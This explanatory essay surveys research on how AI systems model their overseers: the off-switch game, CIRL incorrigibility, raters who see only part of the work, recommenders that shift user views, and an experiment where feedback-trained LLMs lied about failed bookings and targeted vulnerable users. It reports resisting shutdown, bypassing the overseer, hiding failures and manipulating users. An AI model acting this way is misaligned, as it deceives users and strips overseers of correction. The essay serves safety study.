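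A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* proves a version of the result for searches with a length limit. Two copies cooperate if the limit is high enough. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have checked this kind of cooperation by machine.

FairBot predicts its opponent entirely by mechanism. It doesn't use the points, the opponent's goals or the opponent's options. It therefore doesn't need the rationality assumption, and it will cooperate even with a program that cooperates with everyone for no reason. It needs to read the opponent's code, which the autonomy assumption rules out, and that code has to be what the opponent actually runs.

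Barasz and colleagues regard cooperating with an unconditional cooperator as a waste, since FairBot could have defected and scored 3. Before cooperating, their improved program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this proof using the extra axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without the axiom, it couldn't prove that another PrudentBot would defect against that program, and the two would fail to cooperate.

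PrudentBot thus checks what its opponent would do in a game that isn't taking place. This is easier to make sense of than the five-and-ten program's reasoning about the $10, because PrudentBot changes only the opponent's input, and the opponent's code determines a move against every program it might meet.

The person who decides which program to submit still has to compare options. The table gives her score for each choice.

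| Her program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Against each of these four opponents, PrudentBot does at least as well as any other program in the table. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense in which one such program could be best against all opponents, but ran into several obstacles. Her choice therefore depends on which programs she expects to meet, and she has to predict that before she can read any of them.

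## How an AI system under oversight models its overseer

FairBot can ignore its opponent's goals because it can read the opponent's code. An AI system rarely has this kind of access to its overseer, the person or system that evaluates it, corrects it or can stop it. But it may still have to predict, for example, whether the overseer will approve a plan. Researchers have modelled overseers by their options, as people who approve what is good for them, and by their mechanism, as processes that turn the system's outputs into clicks or ratings. The choice of model affects whether the system has any reason to let the overseer stop it.

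### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a plan and a human who may want to stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what the plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0 to her.

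Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If the robot waits, suppose she knows what the plan is worth but makes the wrong decision with probability e. A good plan then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

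This value is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. An overseer who never errs raises the value from 7 to 9 because she stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly simplifies the overseer by giving her a single probability of acting rationally.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the overseer is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident the plan is good. A robot that is certain gains nothing by waiting. If it is sure the plan is worth +10, and the overseer makes a mistake with probability e, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so any chance of a mistake is a reason to go ahead without her.

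People tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and the softmax rule can represent this. With β at 0.2 per point, the overseer stops the good plan 12 percent of the time and allows the bad one 2 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 7.9, so the robot waits. With β at 0.1, these figures rise to 27 and 12 percent, waiting is worth 6.3, and the robot acts at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a robot is sometimes right to act without waiting. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

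A designer could strengthen the robot's incentive to wait by making it less certain about what people want, but this can also make it less useful. In simulations of the game, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which recasts the game in Harsanyi's terms by letting chance choose the plan's value before anyone moves, describes the same balance. A robot that is too certain may not listen to an overseer it considers irrational, and one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is little help.

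### Why the overseer's freedom doesn't matter

The perfect overseer in the example approves 90 percent of plans. Suppose another overseer also approves 90 percent, but chooses them at random. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.9 × 7, or 6.3, which is less than the 7 the robot expects from acting at once. The robot gains from waiting only with the first overseer, because her decisions depend on what the plan is worth.

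Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that separates the two effects for a robot whose beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Compared with the better of acting and switching itself off, the robot gains from waiting

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

A correction is the overseer's decision to override what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. The slope is how fast the probability of approval rises with the plan's value, and E averages it over the robot's beliefs.

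The plan worth +10 or −20 has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 9. For a bell curve with the same mean and spread, and an overseer who never errs, the first term is 2.65 and the second is 7 × 0.22, or about 1.53, so waiting raises the robot's expected payoff by about 1.12. If the overseer's approval didn't depend on the plan's value, the slope would be zero and waiting could only lower that payoff.

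The paper describes the useless overseer as one whom the robot treats as "an ordinary part of the environment", modelled by a chance node instead of a decision node. But the calculation also assumes that the chance node is independent of the plan's value, and the result depends on that assumption. Without it, an overseer can be useful even if the robot doesn't regard her as making a choice. Suppose the plan is to run a machine that does harm only if it overheats. A thermal cut-out has no beliefs or goals and could not have chosen otherwise, but one that trips when the machine overheats, and errs with probability e, gives the robot the same 9 − 11e.

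There is a practical reason to have a person in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she can't write down everything she values, so nobody can build a sensor that detects when a plan conflicts with her values. Her decisions may be the best available evidence of those values, but that would be just as true if her brain were fully deterministic.

The game therefore needs a form of the rationality assumption, because the overseer has to be more likely to approve better plans. An overseer who always decided wrongly would be worth −2 to a robot that obeyed her, but a robot that could do the opposite of what she decided would get the full 9. A robot can learn from any overseer whose decisions are reliably linked to the plan's value, but it benefits from deferring to her only if that link makes her favor better plans.

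### How confidence weakens the reason to defer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) examines an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for its user. In one version, the assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to her. In another, the range is −10 to 90. The table compares both versions with the robot's plan. The last column gives the highest error rate at which deferring is still better than acting at once.

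| What the system believes the plan is worth | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| +10 (probability 0.9) or −20 (0.1) | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| +10 (probability 0.99) or −20 (0.01) | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| Anything from −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |

In the last row, if the assistant thinks there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer will be misleading, it books without asking. It might mishear her, or she might lie or be wrong about what she wants. Neth points out that if the assistant is confident enough, it can skip asking at any error rate above zero.

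An assistant that no longer defers to its overseer may still treat her objections as evidence, but that evidence may not be enough to stop it. In the case of the robot's plan, suppose the overseer says "stop" and she errs 20 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the plan is bad rises from 0.1 to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. The plan is still worth about +0.8 on average, so a robot that only has to consider her objection will carry on. If she errs only 10 percent of the time, her "stop" raises the probability to 0.5, the plan's average value falls to −5, and the robot stops.

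One reply is that the robot is right to carry on, since nobody should always obey an unreliable overseer. Neth accepts this when the robot's starting probabilities are sensible. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want. If the robot defers only when its starting probabilities are about right, designers have to get those right instead, which may be just as hard.

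The table also shows that if a robot learns by other means and its confidence in the plan rises from 0.9 to 0.99, it will tolerate an error rate of only 2 percent from the overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the overseer being the robot's only source of information about its goal. If there are other sources, the robot may do better to consult those and make the decision itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI system whatever its goal, but makes an exception for systems that have well-founded uncertainty about their goal and correctly see people as the source of that goal. It says this exception depends on what other information the system can get.

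If the system has learned correctly, its growing independence may do no harm, because it will do what the overseer wants anyway. But an off switch is mainly for cases where something has gone wrong, including in how the system learns.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only she knows which. The action is therefore worth either 2 or −50 to her. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

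The faulty system values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it ranks that action best whatever θ is. It learns something about θ from an order to shut down, but it doesn't learn of the sign error, so it has no reason to obey. The loss of 50 occurs in 5 percent of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2 from the game, so she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

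If the system must obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations, she can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it does anything else, which gives her an average of 0.9. Carey adds that this protection can fail if the system can prevent the order from being given. He concludes that designers should look for guarantees that depend on one small, verified part of the system working correctly, rather than on all of the system's beliefs being right.

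The theorem still holds for a system without such errors, as Carey agrees. But it offers the least protection when the system is confidently wrong, which is when the overseer most needs the switch.

Neth also questions whether AI systems will value information. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it might be misleading. Exact updating also takes too much computation in general, so a realistic system should have some doubt about how it will respond to what it learns. Whether this objection applies depends on how people build the system, whereas any human overseer could give misleading answers.

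Neth argues that even if failures to defer might be rare in practice, a single irreversible mistake could be enough to make them a concern, and that people often send misleading signals about what they want. These are reasons not to treat the off-switch game as a guarantee that a system will defer, but they don't undermine its explanation of when a system has an incentive to defer.

### When the overseer and the system know different things

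A perfectly rational overseer can still make the wrong decision if she lacks information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the code is worth, and not running it is worth 0.

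| | Code suits the old version | Code suits the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version installed | 3 | −5 |
| New version installed | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. With the old version, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2, or −1, on average, so she refuses. With the new version it is worth (−1 + 5)/2, or 2, so she agrees. The overall average is (−1 + 5)/4, or 1.

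They do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. The user gives the same answers as before, but now she refuses only when the code would crash her computer. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The assistant bypasses her half the time, although both want the same thing and neither makes a reasoning mistake.

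Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to a user who knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the user knows. Between these extremes, they construct cases where the assistant defers less when the user has more information, or when the two can exchange a limited number of messages. Extra information never lowers the pair's expected payoff, so the most useful arrangement may not be the one that gives the user the most control.

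An assistant that predicts its overseer by her options therefore needs to know what she believes as well as what she wants, as the baker did with the café's owner. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL-type system will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of these are that the system knows what the human has observed and that she never asks for a shutdown when none is needed.

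### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers have trained many language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a simple version, a person compares two outputs and picks the better one. The training algorithm assumes that she follows the softmax rule, so if one output is worth 6 to her, the other is worth 4 and β is 1, she picks the first with probability 0.88. The algorithm uses this rule to calculate values from her choices. If she picks the first output 88 percent of the time, it calculates that the first is worth about 2 more than the second. With unlimited comparisons, this gives the value of every output up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which output is best.

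Here the training algorithm contains a model of the overseer. The trained system may contain one too.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study what happens when the rater sees only part of what the system did. They assume that she forms a belief about the rest and chooses by the softmax rule, using the value she expects. The algorithm, however, treats her choices as if she had seen everything, so it trains the system to do whatever looks best to her.

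Suppose an assistant has to install a program, and the rater sees only a log. A failed installation is worth −5 if the log reports it and −8 if the log omits it, because then nobody knows to fix it. Never trying is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the program, the rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant never tried. If she gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.1, she values that log at −0.8. She therefore prefers it to an honest report of failure, and training rewards hiding the failure, which is the worse outcome. She would prefer the honest report only if she gave a hidden failure a probability above 5/8.

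Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", in which a system gets better ratings by making people overestimate its work more than they otherwise would. They also define "overjustification", in which a system does worse work to stop people from underestimating it. They compare this to a PhD student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could describe last week's work in fifteen minutes, but she spends the whole hour on it and leaves no time to plan what comes next.

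The paper proves that at least one of these problems must occur if no policy both earns the best ratings and is truly the best. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater, but not that the system intends to deceive or even has a representation of the rater.

The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. She would then know how often the system has failed when the log shows no error, and her ratings would be right on average. She could even rate the system correctly without seeing its work, in effect predicting it by mechanism. Lang and colleagues consider this case unrealistic.

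A more practical remedy is to give the training algorithm a better model of the rater, including what she sees and how she interprets it. In four small simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy. The corrected method found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. But if two outcomes always look the same to the rater, the algorithm can learn from her choices at most the average value she expects from them, and more ratings won't show which she prefers.

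Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar ambiguity, but theirs arises because an observer doesn't know how someone chooses. Lang and colleagues give the algorithm the rater's exact choice rule and beliefs, and it still may not be able to infer what she wants. They regard their model of the rater as optimistic because real raters also make mistakes that the softmax rule doesn't describe.

### An overseer whom the system can change

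In the cases so far, the system's outputs have affected what the overseer believes but not what she wants. A system that recommends articles may affect both. Its users are overseers in a limited sense, because they evaluate its recommendations through their clicks.

Some researchers worry that such a system could push people towards extreme views, which make their clicks easier to predict. As a remedy, Tom Everitt and others proposed in 2021 that the system record a user's opinions at the start and choose articles to maximise the clicks that a model predicts from those opinions. Since the prediction uses only the original opinions, changing them later does not appear to increase the predicted clicks.

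Kenton and colleagues show that this depends on where the model comes from. Suppose people with moderate views click on 10 of every 100 moderate articles and 8 of every 100 strident ones. After reading strident articles for a while, they come to like them and click on 14 of every 100. If half of the past data comes from before this change and half from after it, they average 11 clicks per 100 strident articles. A model fitted to this data predicts more clicks for strident articles than for moderate ones, so the system recommends strident articles.

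If strident articles had not changed people's opinions, the data would have shown 8 clicks per 100, and the system would have recommended moderate articles. Its policy therefore depends on how its recommendations change people, although it never calculates that change. In the ordinary influence diagram, nothing connects the users' later opinions to the predicted clicks. The connection appears only when Kenton and colleagues add mechanism nodes, which represent the rule that determines each variable. The rule for how people's opinions change affects the rule for predicting clicks, which affects the system's policy.

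They accept that the original proposal was probably about a different kind of model, one that isn't based on data about how users reacted to past recommendations. With that kind of model the remedy might work as intended, but the influence diagram is the same for both kinds.

The click model predicts people by mechanism, using a rule fitted to their past clicks. That is enough for the system to benefit from changing its users, even if it doesn't represent them as having opinions.

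### Approval as evidence and approval as a goal

Half of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's autonomy assumption, as they apply it, is that the other agent's goals stay fixed. The strident articles influence people only by being read, but if they change what people want to read, this half of the assumption no longer holds. A planner that allows for such changes has to model how each of its outputs would affect the overseer's goals.

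The assumption that no agent can look inside another usually holds for the AI system, which sees only what its developers say and do, but not for the developers, who can inspect and retrain it. Some overseers, however, are programs, such as automatic graders. A system that could read a grader's code could predict its scores the way FairBot predicts an opponent, without assuming that the grader is rational.

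Whether a system gains by influencing its overseer depends on why it seeks her approval. If the robot could present the earlier plan, worth +10 or −20, so persuasively that the overseer always approved, her approval would carry no information, and waiting for it would be worth 7, the same as acting at once. A robot whose goal is her benefit would then lose the extra 2 points that an honest answer from a reliable overseer provides, so it has a reason to keep her well informed.

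By contrast, a system that gets 1 point for every approval averages 0.9 if it presents plans honestly to a perfect overseer and 1 if it always persuades her. Both systems could have the same model of how she reacts, but they would use it differently because this one treats her approval as the goal, while the other treats it as evidence about its goal.

The first system isn't entirely safe either. If its goal is to satisfy whatever preferences the overseer ends up with, it may gain by changing her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Neth mentions this possibility and sets it aside, noting that it would remain a problem even for a system that always let people switch it off.

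### Training on the approval of users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model is trained to win users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. It talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave it a thumbs up or down. The researchers then trained the model on these ratings and repeated the process several times.

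In one of the four kinds of conversation, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with the user's views. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who rewarded it for doing so. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model had shown almost none of them.

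It is unrealistic for every user to react in such exploitable ways, so the researchers then varied the proportion of users who did in the therapy conversations. Descriptions of the users suggested that some were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the rest made their own decisions. Even when only 2 percent of users were gullible or dependent, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

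Average ratings would hardly reveal this targeting. Suppose vulnerable users approve of sound advice 40 percent of the time and of harmful encouragement 95 percent of the time. If they make up 2 percent of users, giving them harmful encouragement instead of sound advice raises the overall approval rate by only 0.02 × 55, or 1.1 percentage points. Training can still respond to the 55-point difference among vulnerable users because it adjusts the chatbot's responses to each kind of user.

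As a remedy, adding safety examples throughout training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but it sometimes led the chatbot to learn subtler manipulation. The manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

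This 2024 work used simulated users and a model that was small even then. Williams and colleagues say that the simulated users' ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting. The experiments show that training can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how often real users reward it or how current systems behave. A study by Wen and others from the same year, which Williams and colleagues cite, gave some evidence that the problem extended beyond this design. In that study, training on human feedback led language models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and programming questions.

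It is harder to tell what the chatbot had learned about its users. It must have had some way to separate those who would reward harmful encouragement from those who wouldn't. It may have learned fixed links between phrases in a description and styles of reply, or something closer to a model of what each user believed and wanted, since either would explain the behaviour.

The researchers also examined private notes that the chatbots could write before answering. Some notes were consistent with deliberate strategy. More often, the chatbots gave reasons why the reply that training had rewarded was good for the user. If training distorts such notes, they are weak evidence of how a system predicts the people who rate it.

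An experiment of the kind Kenton and colleagues propose could help distinguish a fixed habit from a model of the overseer. Researchers could tell a trained chatbot, without training it further, that users who once rewarded flattery now punish it. A chatbot with a fixed habit would keep flattering anyone whose description contained the familiar cues, while one that predicted ratings from what users want should stop, if ratings were still its goal. The result would also matter for testing, because a fixed habit should appear whenever the cues do, but a chatbot that models its raters might behave differently with a tester than with the users it was trained on.
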